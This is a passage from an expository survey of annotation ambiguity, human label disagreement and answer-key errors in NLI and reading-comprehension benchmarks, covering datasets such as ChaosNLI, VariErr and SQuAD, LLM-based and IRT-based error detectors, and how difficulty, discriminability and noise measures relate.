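Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, studied the second case directly. Their dataset, AmbiEnt, has 1,645 sentence pairs, of which 35.2% are ambiguous. Linguists gave each ambiguous pair a set of labels and rewrote the sentence once for each reading. Nine crowdworkers then labelled the original and the rewritten versions. For example, the hypothesis "John and Anna are not a couple" got the following votes:

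| Premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Anna are married. | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| John and Anna are both married. | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| John and Anna are married to each other. | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Agreement on the ambiguous pairs rose from 0.12 to 0.67 after rewriting, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so most of the disagreement on these pairs came from the wording. Individual workers could also see more than one meaning when asked. They accepted 96.7% of the linguists' readings as possible, although they also accepted 46.7% of the distractors, which were near-paraphrases produced by a translation program.

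Liu and colleagues deliberately looked for ambiguous sentences, so their experiment can't show how much of the disagreement in SNLI or MultiNLI comes from ambiguous wording. A large share of the conclusions in Jiang and de Marneffe's sample were merely uncertain, which suggests that rewriting would help less there.

Asking annotators to explain their labels gives more direct evidence. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted the explanations in two such datasets, VariErr and LiveNLI, into eight types of reasoning. In one example, two annotators both argued that the premise did not mention something, but one labeled the pair neutral and the other labeled it a contradiction. They understood the sentences the same way and disagreed only about what the labels mean. Annotators who agree on a label can also have different reasons for choosing it. In VariErr, the types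 of reasoning matched at a rate of 0.76 when all four annotators chose the same label, and at 0.50 when their votes split 2-1-1. In LiveNLI, the corresponding rates were 0.62 and 0.54.

Hong and colleagues also found that the four VariErr annotators differed in how often they chose neutral. One chose it for 44% of their labels and another for nearly 60%. With so few annotators, the spread of labels on an item depends partly on who labeled it.

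### Several answers to one question

In question answering, readers can disagree about what the question means or about how to state the answer. AmbigQA (2020), which inspired the annotation of AmbiEnt, deals with the first problem. Its annotators looked for every plausible answer to questions from NQ-open, a benchmark that gives the system no passage, and rewrote the question once for each answer. The dataset covers 14,042 questions. More than half of the NQ-open questions were ambiguous, often because they could refer to several events or entities.

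Without the lighthouse passage from earlier, "When did the lighthouse open?" could refer to any lighthouse. The passage narrows the question to two, the town's first lighthouse, which opened in 1874, and its steel replacement. The rewritten question "When did the town's first lighthouse open?" has one answer. SQuAD's passages rule out many of the readings that make NQ-open questions ambiguous, so SQuAD probably has a smaller share of ambiguous questions.

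In SQuAD, the wording of answers causes more trouble. In the lighthouse example, two annotators marked "Storms in the winter of 1891" and a third marked only "Storms", but all three understood the question in the same way. Accepting both spans solves only part of the problem, because a sensible span that no annotator marked still fails exact match.

A question can also have many correct answers without being ambiguous. "Name a town with a lighthouse" has a clear meaning and a very long list of answers. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates such questions from ambiguous ones and leaves them out when scoring response quality, because no finite list of gold answers could cover them. It also distinguishes obviously incomplete questions, such as "Who won?", from those whose ambiguity only someone who knows the facts would notice.

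Human disagreement is therefore easier to measure on entailment items than on questions, because entropy can be computed directly from votes on three fixed labels. For free answers, someone first has to decide which ones count as the same. The three lighthouse annotators' spans have an entropy of 0.92 bits if the two wordings count as different answers and 0 if they count as one. Even after that decision, a high entropy could mean that the question has several readings or that one reading has several answers. Similarly, a split between entailment and neutral does not show whether readers saw two meanings or one uncertain conclusion.

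### Majority label or full distribution

The case for scoring against the majority label is mostly practical. Accuracy is easy to interpret, and a few votes per item are enough to compute it. Nie and colleagues paid up to 50 cents for ten labels, so 100 labels for each of 10,000 items would cost about $50,000. Many applications also need a single decision. As Jiang and de Marneffe point out, a fact-checking system eventually has to decide whether a claim counts as disinformation.

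Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argue for scoring models on how well they predict the full distribution of human judgements. The builders of these datasets asked ordinary readers what they would infer instead of giving them strict rules, so models should learn any disagreement among those readers too. A system that predicts this disagreement can also report it to the application that uses it, which can then handle it as needed. Nie and colleagues add that strong models make many of their remaining errors on items with low agreement, where higher accuracy may only reflect better guesses about which label got slightly more votes.

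The argument for using the full distribution of labels is most convincing for these divided items. Most of Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's pairs had a single cluster of ratings. In a pilot study by Nie and colleagues, SNLI items whose five original labels all matched had an average entropy of 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI items in ChaosNLI. Using only the majority label loses little information on clear items. Scoring a model against the full distribution on these items could even reward it for predicting votes that may be mistakes, such as the six minority votes on an item split 94, 5 and 1.

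A third option is to give each item a set of acceptable labels. Liu and colleagues prefer this when the wording is ambiguous, because a set records which readings exist rather than how many people noticed each one. Their example "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" can express worry or report bad news. Only two of nine workers chose the label for the second reading, but that reading is just as legitimate. Jiang and de Marneffe also favour sets, partly because a single extra label such as "complicated" wouldn't show which labels people disagree about. The drawback is that sets need a cut-off, and theirs, which counted a label as present if at least 20 of 100 people chose it, would exclude many valid minority readings.

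### Language models and the distribution of human labels

Many studies measure how close a model comes to the human distribution with the Jensen–Shannon distance. If p is the human distribution, q is the model's and m is their average, the distance is

D = √(½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m))

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no label in common. Nie and colleagues compared the 100 labels with RoBERTa-large, with a baseline that gives each label a third, and with the second group of 100 people:

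| Distance from the 100 labels | SNLI items | MultiNLI items |
|---|---|---|
| A third for each label | 0.383 | 0.302 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.221 | 0.311 |
| Second group of people | 0.061 | 0.070 |

On MultiNLI, RoBERTa-large's judgments were slightly further from people's than the baseline's were, although it had the highest accuracy of the nine models. Newer models come closer but still do not match people. *Lost in Inference* tested Llama and Mistral models on ChaosNLI and found that larger models resemble people more, but not as much as two groups of people resemble each other. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) confirms this finding.

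Li and colleagues had 32 language models each choose one label per item, then compared the share of models choosing each label with the human shares in ChaosNLI. They used the error formula for m human votes in reverse to find how many people would have given an equally good estimate. The models' estimate was only as good as one from 2.3 people on MultiNLI and 3.8 on SNLI, fewer than the five annotators whose votes are already in the datasets. Adding more models of the same kind would raise these figures to only about 2.4 and 4.0, because the models tend to differ from people in the same direction.

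Models' votes differ most from people's on the items where people disagree most. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine models' votes with the human votes in ChaosNLI using total variation distance, the share of votes that would have to change to make the two distributions equal. The distance was 0.19 for the third of items with the lowest human entropy, 0.26 for the middle third and 0.35 for the highest. Some increase is inevitable because nine votes are a noisy sample of a divided population, but nine independent human votes would be off by only about 0.18 on average, even on an item that people split evenly between the three labels. The likelier explanation is that the models often settle on the same answer where people are divided.

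Reasoning before answering helps models match the distribution of human answers a little. Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured seven open reasoning models' answer probabilities on ChaosNLI before and after the models wrote out their reasoning. On the MultiNLI items, the probabilities moved closer to the human distribution for six of the seven models, while accuracy fell for five. Each model was then given the reasoning that the others had written. The choice of reasoning text accounted for more than 99% of the variation in accuracy on these items, but the model that read it accounted for 83% of the variation in distance from the human distribution. The reasoning usually ends in an explicit conclusion, which determines the top answer but does little to determine how the remaining probability is divided.

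Explanations that support several labels could provide that guidance. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, gave GPT-4o a few explanations for each of 341 items and measured its distance from ChaosNLI:

| What GPT-4o received | Distance |
|---|---|
| The item alone | 0.263 |
| One model-written explanation for each label | 0.242 |
| Four human labels with human explanations | 0.207 |
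| The same labels with model-written explanations | 0.209 |

Model-written explanations worked as well as human ones, as long as human labels determined how many explanations supported each answer. Without those labels, most of the improvement disappeared, and Llama 3 did slightly worse than with no explanations. So the explanations may contribute less than the four human labels that come with them. *EVADE* (2025) used a model to remove invalid explanations, which brought the remaining labels closer to ChaosNLI's distribution. A very strict filter moved them away again, apparently because it also removed valid minority views.

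Training on the distributions has a larger effect. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, had a 7-billion-parameter model state a probability for each label and rewarded it for matching the human shares, with higher rewards on items that divided people more. For comparison, they trained another copy to favour the majority label:

| Model on ChaosNLI | Distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.375 | 60.3% |
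| Trained on majority labels | 0.477 | 69.9% |
| Trained on label distributions | 0.181 | 76.8% |

Training on majority labels improved accuracy but moved the model further from the human distribution, because it learned to give one label high probability even where people disagree. Training on the label distribution improved accuracy and brought the model closer to the human distribution. The remaining distance of 0.181 is still more than twice the distance between Nie and colleagues' two groups of people. The model may also have partly learned the labelling habits of ChaosNLI's annotators, which might not carry over to a benchmark labelled by other people.

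## Noise: wrong answer keys and unreliable labels

Some of the minority votes on a divided item are mistakes, and sometimes the majority is mistaken too. A common measure of label noise, one minus the agreement among annotators, is a poor guide to both. Two invented items, each labelled by five people, show why:

| Premise and hypothesis | Votes | One minus agreement | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
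| "Ana watched the man with a telescope." / "Ana used a telescope." | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 0.4 | Defensible |
| "A pen and a notebook cost $11 together, and the notebook costs $10 more than the pen." / "The pen costs $1." | 5 entailment | 0 | Wrong |

In the first item, two people thought the telescope belonged to the man. That is a valid reading, so nobody made a mistake. In the second, the pen costs 50 cents and the correct label is contradiction, but all five people just subtracted 10 from 11. The measure rates the first label as noisy and the second as perfectly clean.

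More votes would not help, because many readers would still see the other meaning of the first sentence and many would still get the sum wrong. Majority voting is good at removing mistakes that people make independently. On ChaosNLI's easy check items, workers were wrong about 8% of the time. If five people each had an independent 8% chance of error, three or more would be wrong on fewer than one item in 200. Most wrong labels that survive a vote are therefore ones that several people had the same reason to choose, and these cannot be found by checking whether annotators agree.

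### Asking annotators to reconsider

Weber-Genzel and colleagues built the VariErr dataset to separate errors from valid disagreement. Three Master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers worked through 500 MultiNLI items from ChaosNLI twice:

1. Each annotator gave an item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. This produced 1,933 explanations.
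2. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each item without names, including their own. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, which produced 7,732 judgments.

A label counts as an error if no annotator who chose it still accepts their own explanation for it. In one item, the premise says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5." Two annotators chose neutral because the premise gives no maximum price. One chose entailment and one chose contradiction, but both rejected their own explanations in the second round, so only neutral remained. Two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation for contradiction, so that label would have been kept if the decision had been based on the other annotators' judgments.

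The 500 items received 878 distinct labels in the first round, and 129 of these (14.7%) were errors. The error rate was 25% for contradiction, 20% for entailment and 6% for neutral. Removing the errors lowered the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so a good deal of the disagreement was valid. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report self-identified errors on 188 items. This figure must include items on which someone withdrew an explanation but the label still counted as valid, since only 129 labels were errors.

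These rates do not apply to MultiNLI as a whole, because ChaosNLI contains only items on which annotators disagreed. The 129 errors are labels given by the new annotators, not answers in the benchmark's key.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the dataset under two definitions of error. When they counted every departure from the consensus label as an error, the odds of an error were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others. When they counted only labels that annotators themselves withdrew, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items. The first result partly follows from the method, because the researchers used the same annotations to identify ambiguous items. Even so, the reversal is strong evidence against using one minus agreement as a measure of label error, because it rises on the items where annotators are most likely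 to stand by their labels.

The reanalysis also reveals a weakness in VariErr's definition of an error. How often people withdrew a label depended far more on the person than on the item. By the model's estimates, a typical annotator withdraws about 7% of labels, while one who is a standard deviation more self-critical withdraws about 21%. With only four annotators, the number of errors depended heavily on who they were. If the majority of the other three had decided, 236 labels would have counted as errors instead of 129.

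### How well detectors find the errors

Weber-Genzel and colleagues used the 129 errors to test error detectors. Each detector ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. Average precision summarises a ranking by taking the share of errors among the labels ranked so far at each real error, then averaging these shares. It is 100% if all the errors come first and about 14.7% for a random order.

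| Basis of the ranking | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 | Average precision, combined with vote counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7% | 14.7 | |
| Low confidence during training | 22.8% | 23.7 | 50.4% |
| High variability during training | 22.3% | 22.7 | 50.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.6% | 21.0 | 37.6% |
| GPT-4 | 31.3% | 46.0 | 47.4% |
| Votes of 100 crowdworkers | 32.5% | 35.0 | 49.8% |
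| Votes of the four annotators | 40.8% | 42.0 | 40.8% |
| The other annotators' judgments | 46.5% | 47.0 | 47.8% |

Low confidence during training perfectly identified the labels that Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped on purpose, but on VariErr it detected errors only slightly better than chance. The network had only VariErr's small set of labels to learn from, and natural errors are harder to detect than labels flipped on easy items.

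GPT-4's top 100 contained nearly as many label errors as the human judges' top 100, although the rest of its ranking was worse. It had an advantage over the training-based methods because it read the annotators' explanations. The four annotators' vote counts also had an advantage, because a label counted as an error only if everyone who had chosen it changed their minds, which is more likely when fewer people chose it.

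Ranking labels by the number of annotators who chose them and breaking ties by the network's confidence gave the best result, so votes and training behaviour evidently contain different information. The detectors also made different mistakes: between 18 and 30 of the top 100 labels from the training-based methods were correct labels on items with only one valid answer. GPT-4 and the human rankings included at most 11 such labels, so most of their false alarms were valid labels on items with more than one valid answer.

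*EVADE* replaced the annotators with four open language models, which wrote explanations for the possible labels and then scored their validity. Its best set-up, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that saw all four models' explanations, had an average precision of 26.8%. The others ranged from 13.6% to 22.6%, and the small models were close to chance.

The same paper tested whether removing errors improves training. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on VariErr's first-round labels reached an F1 of 0.62 on other ChaosNLI items. Removing the labels that annotators had withdrawn lowered F1 to 0.61 and moved the model's predictions further from the crowd's distribution. Removing labels that a language model had flagged raised F1 to between 0.63 and 0.68, depending on the set-up, but usually didn't bring the predictions closer to that distribution. Perhaps many ordinary readers would still choose some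 of the labels that trained linguists withdraw on reflection.

### An audit of reading-comprehension questions

For questions with free-form answers, the answer key can be wrong or incomplete, or the question itself can be flawed. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, looked for all of these faults in fifteen older benchmarks. They wanted to know whether the last few errors of strong models were real failures, which requires a test on which a perfect score is possible. They call tests cleaned to meet this standard platinum benchmarks.

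Three of the fifteen benchmarks test reading comprehension: SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA (whose questions combine facts from several articles) and DROP (whose questions often require counting or arithmetic). The team drew 250 random questions from each and gave them to several leading models. They then inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected the answer key if that was the only error, and removed the question if it was itself faulty.

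From the three samples, they removed 41, 66 and 86 questions, and they corrected between 4 and 6 answers in each. In total, 193 of the 750 questions were too faulty to keep, and 16 had a wrong answer that could be fixed. The paper reports that up to 30% of questions had problems, although they removed 34% of one sample (86 of 250).

Most of these faults are different from a wrong key. The team sorted faulty questions into those that contradict themselves, those with several plausible answers and those with an obvious flaw, such as missing information. In the reading sets, the main problem was open-ended questions for which nobody could list every acceptable answer. Some of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 also make little sense. One is "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" The writer apparently changed "is" to "isn't" in an existing question.

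Since the team looked only at questions that some model had missed, their counts are lower bounds. A wrong answer stays in the key if every model gives that answer, and an ambiguous question stays if every model chooses the reading in the key. This selection also makes the cleaned test somewhat easier for the models that took part, because it removes doubtful questions that any of them missed and keeps those they all passed.

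Faulty items caused more than half of the failures on most of the fifteen benchmarks, but on most of the cleaned versions no model had a perfect score. In one remaining item, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea because "it got full of ink", and the model must decide whether "it" is the pen or the coffee. Most models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, answered incorrectly. The models tested were the leading ones of January 2025, and newer ones may do better. The item still shows why a benchmark's builders can't assume that a question is faulty just because many strong models fail it.

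### Language models as error detectors

Inspecting every failure on a large benchmark takes a lot of time. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used the models' confidence to decide which labels to check first. They studied four datasets for judging whether a text is consistent with a source, a task close to judging entailment.

Their detector combined GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with four different prompts. They averaged the probabilities of the two possible labels over all sixteen combinations and compared the likelier label with the original one. Where the two differed, two of the researchers labelled the item again without seeing either answer, and then discussed the cases on which they disagreed. Each test sample had 160 items:

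| Dataset | Task of the original data | Ensemble disagrees with the label | Label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

Overall, a little under half of the disagreements were errors in the original labels, so replacing the labels with the ensemble's answers would have introduced more errors than it fixed. But when the ensemble's confidence was above 95%, more than two thirds of the disputed labels were wrong. Larger ensembles were better at finding errors, and their results varied less.

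The researchers themselves disagreed about some of the disputed items. Their chance-corrected agreement on these items was 0.49 before discussion and 0.85 after. Ordinary crowdworkers had an agreement of only 0.07 on a larger sample. A corrected answer key therefore also contains some disputed decisions.

Correcting the labels changed the models' scores a great deal. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, while a DeBERTa model that Nahum and colleagues had fine-tuned on uncorrected labels fell from second to eighth place among nine models. Part of GPT-4's gain comes from the correction method. The researchers re-examined a label only if the ensemble, which included GPT-4, disagreed with it, so each correction moved the answer key towards the ensemble's answers. But GPT-4o, which was not in the ensemble, also improved, from 74% to 83%, so the method does not explain all of the improvement.

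### Evidence from response patterns

The detectors described so far use the item's text. Another approach needs only a response matrix that includes both weak and strong models. A wrong key can make an item's discriminability negative, because a strong model that finds the correct answer gets a 0, while a weak model may match the key by guessing or by repeating the annotator's mistake.

Rodriguez and colleagues checked this by rating sixty SQuAD 2.0 development items as correct, flawed or wrong. They took ten items from each of six groups: most negative discriminability, discriminability closest to zero, highest discriminability, lowest difficulty, highest difficulty, and items on which the fitted curves predicted models' answers badly.

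Items with negative discriminability and items with bad predictions were flawed or wrong much more often than the others. The item with the most negative discriminability has the question "Why did demand for rentals decrease?" and the answer "demand for higher quality housing increased". Another item is marked as unanswerable in the key, but the passage does answer the question.

The audit covered only ten items per group, and agreement among the three auditors was low (0.344). The published comparison uses the first auditor's ratings, so the rates could change with a different auditor. The audit supports using negative discriminability as a warning more strongly than it supports any estimate of how many flagged items are bad.

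Larger studies have found similar results. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) calculated the expected range of several item statistics, assuming that one underlying ability explains the models' answers. They flagged items outside that range for expert review. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged items had a problem.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used 114 models from 2023 to 2026 and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four are preference benchmarks, in which a model must choose the response that the key marks as best. The other three are factual multiple-choice sets: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and versions of the mathematics benchmarks MATH and GSM8K. None of the seven benchmarks tests span selection or three-way inference.

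Their method compares two curves for each item:

1. Estimate the models' abilities from items on which generally stronger models do better, and keep these abilities fixed.
2. Fit the four-parameter curve to the item with its ceiling set to 1, so that success rises with ability.
3. Fit the curve again with its ceiling set to 0, so that success falls towards zero as ability rises.
4. Subtract the log-likelihood of the rising curve from that of the falling curve, and divide by the number of models.

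A positive result means that the falling curve fits better and the answer key may be wrong. Suppose that four models, from weakest to strongest, score 1, 1, 0 and 0. A falling curve that gives them chances of 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 of answering correctly gives this pattern a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.35. A rising curve fits best when it is flat at 0.5, which gives the pattern a probability of 0.06. The falling curve's log-likelihood is therefore higher by 0.43 per model.

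An obvious alternative is to let the fit choose the ceiling and flag items where it is low. But most of the estimated ceilings were almost exactly 1, which leaves little to rank by, and the fitting procedure sometimes settled on a poor solution. It gave one mislabelled item a ceiling of 0.73, although a falling curve fitted the answers better. The comparison of two fixed ceilings found more errors than this and the other simple measures:

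| Basis of the ranking | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 | Errors in the top 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling 0 compared with ceiling 1 | 84.3% | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| Failures of the ten strongest models | 76.1% | 89.0% | 91.5% |
| Low ceiling in a free fit | 70.3% | 95.0% | 87.0% |
| Low discriminability in a two-parameter fit | 64.2% | 95.0% | 72.5% |
| Failures of all models | 53.3% | 80.0% | 73.5% |

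The table leaves out items for which either answer is acceptable. In total, the method flagged 874 items, and 81% of them were mislabelled or had two acceptable answers, compared with 3% of the items it did not flag.

These percentages depend on GPT-5.4, which decided which keys were wrong after reading other strong models' arguments for the official answer and for the most popular alternative. Its verdicts are not independent of the strong models' answers, which the detector also relies on. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, though leaving it out hardly changed the ranking. Land and Bikel reviewed the highest-scoring items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 had identified many real errors but had sometimes accepted a key when both answers were defensible. The 95% is encouraging, but it doesn't directly measure how often human experts would reject the key.

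The method also needs enough models. With 29 models covering the same range of ability, 90% of the top 100 were errors, compared with 71% when seven models were used. On the smallest sets, counting how many models failed worked about as well.

Many of the errors came from older datasets. A GSM8K question says that two neighbours each eat four apples a day and asks how many they eat in 30 days. The official answer is 150, and the correct answer, 240, is not among the options that a later benchmark added. A calculus problem originally had a correct key, but the key became wrong when a benchmark made the problem multiple-choice. Another benchmark then copied the wrong key.

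### Telling hard items from wrong keys

All these methods start with items that models fail, but models also fail hard items even when their labels are correct. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image benchmarks, judges found that 31% to 37% of the five most accurate models' errors were on mislabeled images. Discarding every item that the best models fail would therefore have removed many valid items.

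Which models fail an item is more informative than how many fail. Suppose a question about the lighthouse passage asks when the council replaced the tower. The correct span is "two years later", but a weak model may choose "the winter of 1891", the only date nearby. With the correct key, only strong models are marked right, so the item is hard and the rising curve fits. If the key were "the winter of 1891", only weak models would be marked right and the falling curve would fit.

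This reasoning fails when the strongest models also choose the wrong answer. Land and Bikel's method flagged six of 165 GPQA items, although independent experts had confirmed the answers before the benchmark's release. On these items, weak models chose almost at random and so sometimes matched the key, while strong models tended to agree on a plausible wrong option, which is the same pattern that a wrong key produces. Land and Bikel treated all GPQA keys as correct, so some of the six keys may be wrong, but the models' answers cannot show whether they are.

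When every model fails an item, there is no pattern of right and wrong answers to use. Land and Bikel had to leave out 27 items on which all the ordinary language models disagreed with the key, and inspected them by hand. They judged 22 to be mislabelled, 5 to be a matter of taste, and none to be merely hard. However, most of these were preference items whose key favoured a one-sentence answer over a full one. On difficult mathematics or science questions, every model could easily fail because the questions are hard.

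Model answers that are marked wrong provide some evidence about whether the key is correct. Vendrow and colleagues expected models to reject a wrong key together and to disagree with each other when a question is badly written. Agreement on one alternative is therefore a reason to suspect the key, although the GPQA items show that strong models can share a mistake, just as annotators can. Agreement with the key does not prove it correct either, because a model may have learned the key's errors from its training data. On preference benchmarks, one model trained to score responses agreed with 78% of the keys that Land and Bikel's method had flagged, while similar models agreed with 38%.

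The most direct evidence comes from checking the answer without relying on votes by people or models. A short calculation is enough for the apples question, Land and Bikel found the original source of the calculus problem, and an auditor can return to the passage for a SQuAD question. When checking takes rare expertise, later models can help. If stronger models begin to give the official answer, the item was probably hard, but if they continue to give a different answer with reasoning that experts find convincing, the key is probably wrong.

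## How the measures relate to one another and to an item's wording

Kovatchev and Lease found no statistical correlation between model ambiguity, difficulty, discriminability and label noise in the development items of either SQuAD or MultiNLI, which suggests that measuring one of these properties is not enough. Text length and perplexity, which is high when a language model gives a text a low probability, also did not correlate with these properties or with each other.

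They give no coefficients, so it is hard to know how literally to take this. With nearly 10,000 MultiNLI items, even a correlation of 0.02 would be statistically significant. They probably mean that the correlations were weak, not that all fifteen pairs of features were unrelated.

### Where the measures overlap

Other comparisons found clear overlaps. Ethayarajh and colleagues computed PVI and a data map for the SNLI test set with the same model, DistilBERT. PVI closely followed confidence, the average probability of the gold label over training. Among the most extreme tenth of items in each region of the map, average PVI was highest for easy-to-learn items, lowest for hard-to-learn ones and in between for ambiguous ones.

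Much of this overlap follows from the definitions. If the model without input assigns each of the three labels a probability of 1/3, PVI is log₂(3p), where p is the full model's probability for the gold label. An item with p = 0.9 after every epoch has a confidence of 0.9 and a PVI of 1.43 bits. An item with p = 0.07 after every epoch has a confidence of 0.07 and a PVI of −2.25 bits. PVI uses one trained model, while confidence averages p over all epochs, so they can rank items differently only when p changes during training.

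Human disagreement is a separate source of evidence, so its overlap with the model measures is more informative. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta and colleagues checked how often each SNLI annotator agreed with the majority of the other four, then grouped the items by confidence and variability. Average agreement was high for high-confidence items and often low for low-confidence ones. Among items with similar confidence, variability provided little further information about agreement, so a fluctuating prediction is only weak evidence that people disagree.

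Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage (2026), in *Four Quadrants of Difficulty*, tried to replicate the link between annotators' disagreement and model ambiguity on SNLI with three models. They confirmed that the entropy of the annotators' labels was related to training measures, but the ones they name are correctness, confidence and average loss (the size of the model's error), which all describe how hard an item is to learn. Their result supports a link between disagreement and difficulty more than one between disagreement and fluctuation during training.

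With only a few labels per item, a weak correlation between human disagreement and model difficulty could be due to noisy votes. Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, reduced this problem by using ChaosNLI's 100 labels per item. They tested a group of five language models with about a billion parameters, each trained separately on five different parts of the data, and a group of small BERT models of various sizes, all trained on the same data. In both groups, items that divided people tended to be harder for models, but the correlations were fairly low, and difficulty did not rise monotonically with disagreement.

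Measures that use the gold label, such as the share of models that fail an item, nearly always correlated more strongly with human disagreement than measures of the models' uncertainty did. One possible reason is that models often agree on a minority reading, so they count as wrong without being uncertain. ChaosNLI includes only items that divided annotators, which narrows the range of disagreement and probably lowers the correlations.

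### How related measures can have a correlation of zero

A correlation coefficient measures how well a straight line describes a relationship. The relationship between confidence and variability is curved: variability is low for items that the model always gets right and for items that it always gets wrong. Here is an invented example with five items:

| Item | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|
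| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

The average confidence is 0.5 and the average variability is 0.16. To get the numerator of the correlation, multiply each item's two differences from these averages and add up the products:

(−0.4)(−0.11) + (−0.2)(0.04) + (0)(0.14) + (0.2)(0.04) + (0.4)(−0.11) = 0

The correlation between an item's confidence and its variability is zero, even though confidence determines variability exactly. A rank correlation would also be zero, because variability rises and then falls as confidence increases.

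This result depends on having as many hard items as easy ones. With five more copies of item 5, the correlation becomes −0.44. Most SNLI items are easy to learn, so the curve alone probably would not reduce the correlation to zero in SNLI. The correlation also depends on the scale. If each item's final probability equals its confidence, replacing confidence with PVI changes the correlation for these ten items from −0.44 to −0.20. The logarithm in PVI moves the hardest item much further from the others, which gives it more influence.

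Unreliable measurements weaken correlations further. If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of two measures, and their errors are unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Suppose the true correlation between difficulty and human disagreement is 0.5. If the difficulty measure has a reliability of 0.85 and disagreement among five annotators has a reliability of 0.3, the observed correlation would be about 0.25. Even so, Lu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between PVI and annotator agreement on MultiNLI, one of the two datasets on which Kovatchev and Lease found no correlation.

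The two results may differ because the teams measured noise differently. Agreement on a MultiNLI item with a gold label can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1. These three values separate items only coarsely, so Kovatchev and Lease trained DistilBERT to predict disagreement from the text and used its predictions as their measure of noise. This measure leaves out any disagreement that DistilBERT could not predict. They also estimated the discriminability of MultiNLI items from only ten models, so those estimates are very uncertain.

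The noise measure for SQuAD is different and is based on how many words the annotators' answers have in common. About half of the questions had a noise value of zero. The rest include many questions that annotators understood in the same way but answered with spans of different lengths, as in the lighthouse example. There is little reason to expect this kind of noise to be related to how much a model's predictions fluctuate.

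A weak correlation between two measures shows that one cannot replace the other for individual items. Independence is a much stronger claim, because it means that knowing one measure gives no information about the other. Evidence from SNLI shows that difficulty, confidence and human disagreement are not independent. Whether difficulty and discriminability are independent depends on the dataset and on who answers the questions.

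### Surface features of SNLI items

All these measures require annotators or trained models. Features of the text would be much cheaper, and people who build datasets often assume that long sentences and rare words make an item hard. Toborek and colleagues tested this assumption on 3,647 SNLI items. They computed nine features that are meant to capture how hard a text is for people:

- length, word rarity and the variety of parts of speech
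- the average depth of the sentence's grammatical structure
- two scores for how easy the text is to read
- the age at which people learn the words, how concrete the words are, and how many people know them

They added perplexity, measured with BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 before any training on SNLI. They then fine-tuned each model ten times with different random seeds and recorded confidence, variability, correctness and loss at twelve points during training.

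The text features had almost no correlation with the entropy of the annotators' labels or with any of the training measures. They were also only weakly correlated with each other, apart from a few pairs such as length and grammatical depth (0.71). To test whether the features worked better in combination, the team used all of them together in linear and tree-based regressions. R², the share of the variation between items that the predictions account for, was below 0.05 for annotation entropy and below 0.1 for every training measure. Easy-to-learn and ambiguous items also had nearly the same distributions of length, word rarity and the other features the team compared.

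Wording still matters on SNLI, as the annotation artefacts show, but a word's effect on difficulty depends on the item's label. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that entailment items are hardest, and contradiction items easiest, when the premise and hypothesis share no words. A feature that makes one kind of item harder and another kind easier can have almost no correlation with difficulty across the whole dataset. Toborek and colleagues tested no features that account for the label or compare the premise with the hypothesis.

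### Predicting difficulty and discriminability on HotpotQA

Features that compare different parts of an item worked better in a study of question answering. In *Predicting Difficulty and Discrimination of Natural Language Questions*, Byrd and Srivastava (2022) used the multi-paragraph questions of HotpotQA. They trained 148 copies of one network, DFGN, for 1 to 15 epochs on random shares of the training data, which gave them systems of very different strength. They removed questions that all copies got right or all got wrong and kept 4,000 of the rest. They then estimated difficulty with the one-parameter version of IRT and discriminability with the two-parameter version.

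They then tried to predict these values from the question, the answer and the paragraphs. The table shows R² on 1,000 test questions:

| Features | Difficulty | Discriminability |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Word overlap between question, answer and paragraphs | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| BERT's representation of the question | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| BERT's representation of the answer | 0.11 | 0.08 |
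| Readability of the question | 0.00 | 0.03 |
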